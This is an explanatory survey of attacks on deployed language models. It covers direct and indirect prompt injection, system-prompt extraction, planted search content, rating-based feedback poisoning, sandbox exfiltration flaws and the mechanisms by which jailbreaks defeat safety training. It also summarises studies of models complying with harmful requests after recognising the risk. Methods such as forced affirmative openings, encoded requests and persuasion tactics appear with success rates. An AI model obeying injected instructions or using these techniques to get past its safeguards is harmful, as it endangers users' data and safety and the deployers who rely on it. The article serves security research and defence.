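# Jailbreaks, prompt manipulation and feedback attacks on deployed language models: the access each needs and what each achieves

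## What can an ordinary user of a deployed model reach?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, one fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build assistants around these models and offer them to the public through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A model in public use is called a deployed model, and anyone with an account can try to make it misbehave without breaking into the company's systems. A user can steer the model with text, word a request so that the model complies despite being trained to refuse, or rate the model's answers and wait for the company to train on the ratings.

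These attacks all require little more than an account, but they differ greatly in the resources they use, how quickly they work and whose conversations they affect. Most of the difference comes from which part of the assistant each attack acts on.

### Four layers of an assistant

The lowest layer is the weights, billions of numbers that determine which fragment of text the model is likely to produce next. Training sets the weights and ordinary use doesn't change them, so a user at noon gets the same model that another user got at eleven.

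The text given to a deployed model begins with the system prompt, the instructions that a deployer places before the user's text (for example, that the model is a financial assistant and should be concise). The conversation so far comes next, along with any web pages, files or messages that the surrounding software has fetched. The model receives all of this as one stream. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which means that anyone who can supply data can try to supply instructions.

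Many assistants have a third layer, a stored memory, from which the software copies notes into later conversations. The last layer is the periodic training that produces the next version of the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes providers that update their models from time to time on feedback from ordinary users as well as paid annotators.

These four layers are enough to show who can change what, though real products contain more. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the things users encounter besides the model.

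| Layer | What an ordinary user can do | What privileged access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing directly | Edit them or train them further |
| Text in front of the model | Write the user's side of the conversation; publish or send text that the software may fetch | Write the system prompt; decide what the software fetches |
| Stored memory | Influence it through what the assistant reads and notes down | Read and write the store itself |
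| Training of the next version | Rate answers to one's own prompts | Choose the training examples and write the answers in them |

### Ordinary-user and privileged access

NIST sorts attackers by four capabilities. Query access lets an attacker send prompts to the model. Resource control lets them alter documents or pages the model takes in while it runs. Training-data control lets them insert or modify training samples, and model control lets them change the weights.

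Anyone with an account can send prompts, read and rate the answers, and publish text that a model may later read. This ordinary-user access includes query access and the limited resource control that comes with having a web page or an email address. Privileged access is control over the training data (including the written answers in it), the weights or the serving system.

The rating button fits this scheme badly because a rating can end up in the training data, but the user who gives it does not write the training example. In the threat model of Hillel and colleagues, the attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, while the model always writes the answer. They point out that earlier work on poisoned preference data typically assumed an attacker who controlled the answer too. Such an attacker is much stronger, because they can put any sentence into the training set. An attacker who can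 only prompt and rate must first get the model to produce the sentence, which Hillel and colleagues did by asking it to choose between two answers on a coin flip.

Two other cases are also borderline. Several providers let paying customers train a private copy of a model on their own examples. NIST counts this as model control, and it is privileged access even when anyone with a credit card can buy it, because the customer writes the answers the model is trained on. Similarly, anyone who downloads a model with openly released weights has full control of that copy but none over the copy that serves other people. NIST notes that adversarial strings developed on an open model sometimes work against closed ones, so full access to one system can help an ordinary user attack another.

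Some users have more query access than others. A programmer who pays by the request may be able to adjust the randomness of the output or see the probabilities behind each word, but a person typing into a chat window usually cannot. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, uses the standard names for the levels of access. Black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs, grey-box attackers also get limited extra signals such as those probabilities, and white-box attackers have the weights. An ordinary user has black-box access, or at most grey-box access.

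### Safety training, filters and preference tuning

A newly trained model predicts internet text and has no particular tendency to be helpful or to refuse anything, so developers add both tendencies afterwards. NIST describes the sequence used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model. The developer first trains the model on a small set of ideal answers. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the assistant further to give answers that the second model scores highly.

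Safety training uses the same tools for a narrower purpose. Its examples and ratings teach the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a bomb. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, only as reliable as the training behind it. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match its published description of how they should behave, because training lags behind the written rules, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. Much of the work on jailbreaks is a search for such situations.

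Filters are separate programs around the model. An input filter inspects the prompt before the model answers it, and an output filter inspects the answer before it reaches the user. Many are small classifiers or language models trained to recognise harmful text. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service as examples. A user cannot switch a filter off, but can try to write text that it fails to recognise. Filters add protection but are themselves open to attack, and NIST warns that they may fail in the same cases as the model they guard, which would reduce the protection they add.

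Preference tuning is any training that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. The two methods that matter most for feedback attacks are KTO, which learns from approvals or disapprovals of single answers, and DPO, which learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. Both need many judgements, which users provide for free.

Until recently, few people saw much danger in letting users rate a model's answers. Hillel and colleagues collect three reasons: thousands of honest ratings should dilute a malicious one; preference tuning was supposed to change tone, style and safety behaviour but not factual knowledge; and users could not write the answers they rated. The third is a fact about the interface, but the first two are empirical claims that could turn out to be false.

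### The routes, and a quarrel over names

Prompt manipulation means changing a model's behaviour through text alone, whether or not this involves bypassing a safety refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that obtains output the model's safety training or filters should have blocked. A feedback attack uses ratings to move the model towards the attacker's goal in the next round of preference tuning.

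Suppose a supermarket runs a recipe assistant whose system prompt restricts it to cooking. If a user talks it into writing a sonnet about trains, that is prompt manipulation but not a jailbreak, because nobody trained the model to refuse sonnets. Suppose the developer did train the model to refuse obscene verse, and the user gets an obscene limerick by presenting it as a line in a play. This is both prompt manipulation and a jailbreak, because the request overrides the supermarket's instruction and defeats the developer's safety training. Another user leaves the restrictions alone but attempts a feedback attack, approving every answer that recommends one brand of olive oil in the hope that the next version will recommend it to all customers.

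Users often steer models in ways that are not attacks. OpenAI lets users and deployers override its models' default behaviors but not its hard rules. For example, its models should avoid abuse by default, but should generally agree to insult a user who asks for a roast. Whether a prompt counts as an attack therefore depends on what the provider and the deployer permit, and may not be clear from its wording alone.

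Authors disagree about how to classify even the train sonnet. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, distinguishes it from jailbreaking. His definition of injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires an application to join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. The supermarket's assistant does this, so the sonnet is an injection by his definition. NIST would agree, and calls such a case direct prompt injection.

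Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) present a taxonomy built from 932 papers in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They use "prompt injection" only for instructions that arrive through outside data, such as web pages, files and tool results, and classify a user's direct hijacking of a model's instructions as jailbreaking. Giarrusso and colleagues also use "jailbreak" in this wider sense. They had 48 master's students attack a small Italian model, and the jailbreak tasks included getting round arbitrary restrictions in the system prompt and making the model reveal a hidden word, which need not harm anyone.

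OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks software vulnerabilities, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as two names for the same thing in the earlier text of its *LLM01*. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* instead treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, which is nearly the reverse of Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy.

None of these schemes is wrong, but they make the literature hard to read. A success rate for "prompt injection" may refer to a user manipulating a chatbot or a stranger planting instructions in someone else's inbox. The second case is also called indirect prompt injection, and it deserves a separate name because the victim is often the person the assistant is supposed to serve. Names for individual techniques are also inconsistent. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names in 376 papers for a single method, an automated search for strings of characters that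 defeat refusals.

### What to compare

Because labels are of so little help in comparing attacks, it is better to ask the same questions of each one. What access does it need? How much money and skill does it take, how many attempts fail, and how great is the risk of losing an account? How long after the attacker's last action does the first effect appear? A successful jailbreak takes effect in the same conversation, whereas a hostile rating does nothing until the provider trains on it, and the attacker may never learn whether that happened.

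An attack's reach is whose conversations it affects: the attacker's own, one victim's or every user's. Its persistence is how long the effect lasts after the attacker stops. The two can vary independently. An instruction planted in an assistant's stored memory of one user may last for months and affect nobody else, while a poisoned web page may redirect thousands of assistants but stop working the day its owner corrects it.

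Attacks also differ in their effects. Iyer and colleagues separate attacks that succeed when the model outputs harmful text from attacks that succeed when it takes an action, such as calling a tool or writing a file. Content filters address harmful text, while attacks that trigger actions call for access controls and isolation. A feedback attack may instead change what the model tells other users about a subject.

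Most papers report an attack success rate in their headline rather than any of this. The rate is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. Even among jailbreaks, a rate measured in one setup is a poor guide to another. Hong and colleagues argue that the rate belongs to the whole combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. They tested this on 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences and three automated judges, using the same 100 harmful requests throughout. A low rate sometimes meant only that the model had failed to carry out the disguised request. For example, a model that cannot decode a cipher may answer with nonsense, which the judge then scores as safe. The rate also changed when Hong and colleagues judged identical outputs again and altered only the description of the forbidden behaviour given to the judge.

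Success rates are even harder to compare between different kinds of attack, because they count different events. If two attacks both have a 10% success rate, we can conclude almost nothing from that about which is worse. When a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent, and may need only one success. When a feedback attack makes the next version of a model give a false answer to a question 10% of the time, every user who asks that question has a 10% chance of getting the false answer each time, until somebody repairs the model.

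Some attacks do harm that a success rate for forbidden output doesn't measure. Iyer and colleagues cite one that makes reasoning models produce up to 46 times as much intermediate text, which raises the provider's costs, while the final answers stay correct. Another cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute.

There is also no common test for comparing the routes. Iyer and colleagues mapped three major public benchmarks onto a grid of 24 combinations of target and technique. One covers jailbreaks and the other two cover indirect injection against agents, and the jailbreak benchmark shares no combination with the agent ones. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 combinations. Iyer and colleagues also found 414 types of attacks on training in the same papers, but left them off the grid on the ground that they require a fundamentally different threat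 model.

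## How can text alone redirect a model?

Text can redirect a language model because instructions and data reach it in the same sequence, and it has learned only from examples which parts to obey.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, and every token already in the sequence can affect the result. Providers insert special tokens to mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but the model applies the same calculation to these markers and to the text on both sides of them. A sentence in a fetched document can therefore steer the answer just as a sentence in the system prompt can.

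Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can now send the command and the customer's entry separately, so the database treats anything typed into the surname box as a surname, even if it is a command. Deployed language models have no equivalent safeguard, and it is hard to see how one would work without making them much less useful. If a user asks an assistant to read an email from her plumber and follow the instructions in it, those instructions are part of the job. If she asks for a summary, the assistant should report them without following them. Deleting every instruction from incoming documents would make the first request impossible to carry out, so the assistant has to infer from the context what she wants.

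### Training an order of authority

Developers try to solve this by teaching the model which sources of text take priority over others. OpenAI's published order for its own models puts the company's rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Text from web pages, files and tools has no authority of its own.

To train a model on such a ranking, developers collect conversations in which two sources conflict. For example, a system prompt might restrict an assistant to cooking, while a recipe page the assistant fetches contains an instruction to advertise a casino. Training then makes the model more likely to follow the higher-ranking source. The examples must also include harmless instructions from lower-ranking sources, such as a user's request for a shorter answer, or the model may learn to ignore everyone except the deployer.

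Training a model to rank instructions by their source lowers the risk that text will redirect it, and some standard attacks now fail completely against several current models. But following that ranking is still a learned tendency. The model has to judge from the text where an instruction came from and whether it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and an attacker can write text that confuses both judgements. A web page can imitate a message from the deployer, or present its own demand as a necessary step in the user's task. Training covers only some of these tricks, so attackers can look for others.

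### A user against the deployer

In the simplest case, the person who writes the text is also the person who receives the answer. A user who wants a train sonnet from the supermarket's recipe assistant could order the model to forget its rules, and a model that ranks the deployer above the user should decline. A more careful user would avoid open conflict and ask for a poem to pipe onto a railway-themed birthday cake. It is far from clear that the supermarket's rule forbids this. The supermarket wrote a short prompt and could not foresee every request, so the model has to guess what the rule was for. (Getting past a refusal that the developer trained into the model is a different problem, because no gap in the deployer's wording will help.)

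Users can also try to extract the system prompt. The prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can copy, translate or summarise it. An instruction to keep the prompt secret is only more text in that input, and the model may fail to apply it when a request is indirect. An output filter that looks for the prompt's exact wording can block a direct copy but will miss a translation. A model may also respond to such a request by inventing a plausible set of instructions. Attackers can check for this by repeating the request in several new conversations, because invented text tends to change between attempts.

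The effect on the model stays within the user's own conversation, and most of the harm falls on the deployer. A competitor may learn how the product works, or an attacker may learn which tools the assistant can use. A deployer who puts a password in a system prompt should assume that some user will eventually read it.

It is hard to say how often current assistants reveal their prompts. Iyer and colleagues list ten types of attack that extract information by directly manipulating a model's instructions, and none of the three main benchmarks they examined tests any of them. They also found that direct manipulation of instructions is the most versatile technique in their taxonomy. Attackers use it against refusals, tools and hidden information, and to run up a provider's costs.

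### Instructions hidden in someone else's document

Indirect prompt injection is a more serious security problem because the attacker and the victim are different people. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes a user who asks an assistant to sort her unread email. One message from a stranger contains a hidden instruction to send out all her contact information. The assistant has to read the message to sort it, and if it treats the instruction as hers, it carries it out with her permissions. The stranger needs only her email address, not an account with the company that runs the assistant.

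The damage an indirect injection can do depends on the assistant's tools. It can make an assistant mislead its user or, if the assistant can send email or make payments, use those tools against her. Of the 49 types of indirect injection that Iyer and colleagues list, 45 aim to take over the system or its tools, and the other four aim to disrupt the service.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report some of the most recent success rates. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 test cases in which an assistant works on shopping, everyday errands or software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In each case the assistant reads a document containing an attacker's instruction. They compared a fixed attack, which uses the same wording every time, with injections written by a small model that they had trained for the purpose by reinforcement learning (training that rewards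 successful attempts). They had not trained this attacker against any of the six models below.

| Model under attack | Fixed attack, one attempt | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
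| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 0.0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |

Five of these models scored zero on the fixed attack, which shows only that they resist that one familiar attack. Two of the five were DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini model, yet within ten attempts the trained attacker succeeded against DeepSeek's model more than four times as often as against Gemini.

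The last row is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem through training, because SecOPD trains models specifically to resist attackers who adapt. The table has no figure for the same model without that training, so we cannot tell how much it helped. Meta's Muse Spark allows a better comparison. Meta reports that version 1.3 resists injection better than version 1.2, and the trained attacker's success rate within ten attempts did fall, from 35.5% to 22.0%. But after Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further against version 1.2, it succeeded against version 1.3 in 73.9% of cases.

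If every attempt on GPT-6-Luna had the same 21.4% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once within ten attempts in about 91% of cases. It did so in only 47.3%, so its successes must be concentrated in certain cases. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 80% of the GitHub cases but only 15% of the shopping cases. Yin and colleagues had trained the attacker on the GitHub cases, which probably inflates the overall success rate. Results varied similarly on AgentDojo, an older benchmark, where a trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts in 91.4% of the cases set in the workplace chat program Slack and 17.7% of those set in an office suite.

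The tests also left out the monitoring and confirmation steps that a provider may add to a finished product, because Yin and colleagues reached the models through public programming interfaces and ran them in simulated environments. They mention that OpenAI has its own internal attacking model, GPT-Red, but OpenAI has not released the model or its training details.

### Lockdown Mode and the application around the model

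If training cannot guarantee that a model ignores injected instructions, a provider can limit what a redirected model can do. Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant's combined ability to access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. If any one of these is missing, an attacker cannot use injection to steal data.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's ability to send information. OpenAI announced it for enterprise plans in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and switches off file downloads, agent mode and deep research, in which ChatGPT searches many sources and writes a report. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes this as giving up some functionality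 for stricter protection.

Willison welcomed the setting, which has an advantage over training. If ChatGPT cannot contact an outside server, even convincing injected text cannot make it send data there. But the setting limits only the last step of a theft, sending the data out. OpenAI says an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still change ChatGPT's behaviour and cause a wrong answer. It also says the setting cannot guarantee against data theft, because data may still escape through enabled apps or newly discovered techniques.

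In November 2026, the security firm Check Point published one such technique. When ChatGPT writes a web page for a user, the application can show a preview inside a sandbox, an isolated window with few permissions. OpenAI had blocked the preview from opening new windows directly, but TechRadar reports that a second frame inside the preview could still open a pop-up, which escaped both the sandbox and the limits of Lockdown Mode.

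Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* describes an attack in which the victim had to chat with a custom GPT that the attacker had made. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. In the old desktop application, the victim's messages could then go to the attacker's server without a click or any sign on the screen. OpenAI removed the two faulty permissions on 18 September, and Check Point confirmed that the technique no longer worked.

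This failure was in the application around the model. The preview window had faulty permissions, which training the model could not have corrected. Ranking instructions by authority would not have helped much either, because whoever configures a custom GPT writes the instructions that the model is supposed to accept from a deployer.

An earlier leak had a similar cause. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden path to the internet from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files through this path. According to Check Point, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the model operated on the assumption that the environment could not send data out, so it did not recognise the leak as a transfer that it should resist or ask the user about.

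### Text planted for search assistants

A page can also mislead an assistant without giving it any instruction, by stating something false that the assistant repeats. Training a model to prioritize instructions by the authority of their source is of little use here, because there is no instruction to reject. A search assistant is supposed to take facts from web pages, and a comment praising a restaurant looks like the kind of fact it needs.

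Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a cable subscription, to three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses that the agents retrieved belonged to sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. On at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for more than one question, so an attacker who knows neither the user's question nor the agent's searches could still target a page that the agent may retrieve.

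Zhang and colleagues placed software between the search engine and the agent to alter results in transit, because posting false recommendations on the live web would have misled real people. Whenever a search returned a chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the result's short excerpt, recommending a product or business that does not exist. Otherwise, the agent received ordinary results. In one example, the software added a sentence praising Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as highly recommended and cited Reddit.

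With one page altered for each topic, the agents received the added text in 57% to 76% of runs. The finished report named the invented item in 22% to 37% of all runs, and in 38% to 51% of the runs in which the agent received the text. No report named the item when the agent had not received the text. The paper's abstract overstates the result by describing the higher range as a share of all generated reports.

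The attacker's main difficulty, then, is getting the page into the search results. Altering three pages for each topic raised the overall range to 33% to 46%. Results also varied by topic. Among runs that received the text, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. In another test, with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

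Longer pages gave only partial protection. When the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, those words made up less than 4% of the retrieved text. The invented item still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports by agents that had received it.

All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so these figures are not success rates against ChatGPT or Google. The simulation also assumed that a planted comment would survive moderation and reach the search engine's index. However, Zhang and colleagues always put their text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, which probably lowered the figures. For the commercial agents, they could only count citations. User-written sites made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, so it may well be vulnerable. They made up only three of the 748 citations from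 OpenAI's agent, which suggests much less exposure, although an agent can use a page without citing it. The title of 404 Media's article, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, therefore overstates what the experiment shows.

The evidence from live systems is anecdotal. Marketplace mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. A Reddit moderator told 404 Media about a thread in which someone asked for cholesterol advice, waited for replies, then edited the post to add a link to an app. The moderator suspected the app's makers were behind it. After an early version of the Cornell paper became public, Zhang and colleagues learned that a forum about medical supplements had recognised similar attacks and changed its moderation. These cases show that people are trying to plant text, but not how often they succeed.

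Planted text is hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues tried filters that look for unnatural wording and found that the planted passages read more smoothly than ordinary comments, so such a filter would tend to remove the genuine ones. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because a report with an invented item closely resembled the clean report on the same question. Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content, but Zhang pointed out to the same outlet that a moderator can hardly ban restaurant tips.

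An agent can instead ignore sites where users write the content. When Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM, the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They say that it makes reports worse and that the score does not fully capture what first-hand accounts add. They may be right, but the measured loss seems small enough to accept for questions about medicine or money.

### When the text is gone

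Iyer and colleagues note that none of these attacks needs access to the model's weights or training process. The attacks also leave both unchanged, so a user who gets the recipe assistant to write sonnets has to start again in a new conversation. An injected email stops working once it is no longer in the assistant's context, unless the assistant has saved something from it to memory.

Planted web text can last much longer, because it works for as long as search engines return it. Deleting a comment may not end the effect at once, since search indexes take time to update and stored copies of a page can keep the old text. Someone also has to notice the text before it can be deleted. Zhang and colleagues recall an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which went undiscovered for more than a decade. Once the text is fully removed, it no longer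 influences later answers, and the provider does not have to retrain the model. Removal does not undo what an assistant has already done, such as sending a contact list to a stranger.

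## How do jailbreaks get past safety training?

An attacker who wants a forbidden answer faces a harder obstacle than one who wants the model to recommend a restaurant, because the developer has trained the model to refuse the forbidden request no matter who makes it. The attacker needs wording that this training does not cover, or that makes an answer more likely than a refusal. The two best-known explanations of why such wording exists date from 2023 and 2024. Later work has kept the core of both but changed some important details.

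### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways safety training fails. The first, which they called competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a user asks the recipe assistant for an obscene limerick and tells it to open with a cheerful acceptance. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, and the opening looks harmless, so the model writes it. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows a cheerful acceptance, so the limerick is now a likelier continuation than a refusal.

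Wei and colleagues tried a prompt of this kind on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 gave a relevant answer to 22% of them. When they replaced the acceptance with a plain greeting, the figure fell to 6%. Another prompt, which banned the usual vocabulary of refusal, worked on 25% of the requests, and the same prompt with its rules reversed worked on none. These controls are the strongest evidence because they show that the particular instruction mattered and that a long or odd prompt was not enough.

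The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a scheme that writes data as strings of letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few examples of refusing requests in that form. When requests were encoded in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered almost none, as it usually could not read them. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, because each new ability gives attackers another way to write a request.

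They also found that training against one style of attack did not protect against others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format. It seems to have learned to refuse the format more than to detect harm. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect either model's training data, so their results were only indirect evidence for the two explanations. Both models are now obsolete and the figures are dated, but later work still uses the explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as the leading hypothesis and refines them according to the kinds of language that each stage of training covers. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai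 and Kansa (2026) found that combinations of familiar tricks could defeat an open OpenAI model that resisted most of them individually. They attribute this to mismatched generalisation, though a small test on one model cannot exclude other causes.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in an answer safety training has its effect. They took harmful answers and compared two versions of a model at each position, one with safety training and one without. Both versions received the same request and the same preceding tokens. If p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained version gives to a possible next token v, and q(v) is the probability from the other version, the difference between them at that position is

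KL divergence = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

summed over all possible next tokens. The result is zero when the two versions agree exactly. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had changed how the models began an answer to a harmful request, but had done little to change how they would continue a harmful answer already under way.

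Two further experiments support this reading. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced the same model to begin with a short apology and refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%. They then gave safety-trained models the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let them continue, which raised the share of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

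The usual training methods make this shortcut easy to learn. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so training never penalizes what it would write after one. This also helps explain why the cheerful acceptance worked in the earlier experiments, since it moves the model past the few tokens that safety training has changed most.

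Anyone running an open model can write the start of its answer, and some providers have offered programmers this option. Everyone else, including ordinary users of a chat window, has to get the model to produce the opening itself.

Later tests found the same weakness in newer models. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied harmful openings of different lengths. Twenty-five tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they could have missed models that stopped complying without using one, but the counting method probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

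Theoretical work suggests that safety training mainly affects the early tokens of a response for reasons deeper than a poor choice of examples. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this pattern to a model's tendency to continue in line with what it has already written. Because of this tendency, training has little effect at later positions, and successive updates keep changing mainly the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive larger updates because they influence every later prediction.

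Shallow refusal is a common result of standard training, but developers can at least reduce it. Qi and colleagues made refusal extend further into an answer by training on examples that begin harmfully and then switch to refusing. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their difference from the untrained model stays high through both the reasoning and the final answer.

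It is less clear how shallow the refusals of today's leading models are. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training in general as shallow, but cites the 2024 work for the claim.

### Detecting harm without refusing

A jailbroken model often still detects that the request is harmful. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can find one pattern that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work in which some jailbreaks weaken the refusal pattern but leave the harm pattern in place.

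*HARC* (2026) compares how three attacks affect a model's harm and refusal signals. A well-known role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Requests disguised as computer code suppressed both, so they looked much like innocent prompts to the model. Oddly, prompts written by another model suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. In the first and third attacks, both signals came back strongly during the answer, but by then the model was already committed to complying.

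These results strengthen the older explanations. The role-play case looks like competing objectives, because the signal of harm is present but does not lead to a refusal. The code case looks like mismatched generalisation, because the signal is weak. The last attack fits neither explanation neatly.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues turned the late signal into a refusal by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple classifier reading the activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. Only the provider, or someone running an open model, can intervene this way.

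Reasoning before answering does not always stop a model from complying with a harmful request. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) examines cases in which reasoning models identified a risk and then complied anyway. In more than 55% of these cases, the model treated a warning or disclaimer as sufficient and gave the harmful answer with it.

### What each family of attack requires

*Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 published jailbreak methods and the access each needs. Twenty-five need only the ability to send prompts and read answers. Another three also use a substitute model the attacker controls, and the other six need the target model's weights. Seven of the 34 require neither a second model nor any feedback from the target, so an attacker can prepare the prompt in advance and send it once.

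Some of these labels are debatable. Xu and colleagues list LLM-Adaptive as needing only queries and a substitute model, but elsewhere describe it as a white-box attack. Their list also omits attacks that use long runs of examples. The table below groups the methods by what the attacker must do and gives the explanation of failure that seems to fit each group best.

| Family | What the attacker must see | What else it takes | Closest explanation |
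|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written framing and persuasion | Answers | Ordinary writing ability | Competing objectives |
| Disguised or encoded requests | Answers | A code, format or language the model can read | Mismatched generalisation |
| Gradual steering over several turns | Each answer before writing the next message | Patience, or a second model to hold the conversation | Both of the above |
| Long runs of examples | Answers | A model that accepts very long prompts | Competing objectives |
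| Automated search by another model | Many answers | A second model and many queries | Depends on the prompt it finds |
| Token optimisation | Weights of an open model, or token probabilities from the target | Computing power; often a successful transfer | Shallow refusal |

The access requirements should hold for current systems, since they follow from how each method works. The success rates that Xu and colleagues report may not, because the ten models they tested, which run from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, all date from 2025 or earlier. The paper's text also misstates Claude 3.7's average success rate as about 17%, when the figures for the individual attacks average 23.2%.

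### Persuasion that needs no technical skill

In hand-written framing, the attacker gives the model a reason to answer a request. They may present the request as fiction, research or professional work, or assign the model a character who would comply. Neither this framing nor ordinary social persuasion requires knowledge of how models work. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested social persuasion on a large scale in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*.

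They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning on, how to synthesise six regulated substances. They wrote two prompts for each of seven principles of persuasion, one that used the principle and a control that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another language model rated the answers, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people.

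Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added, in the published example | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family member asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
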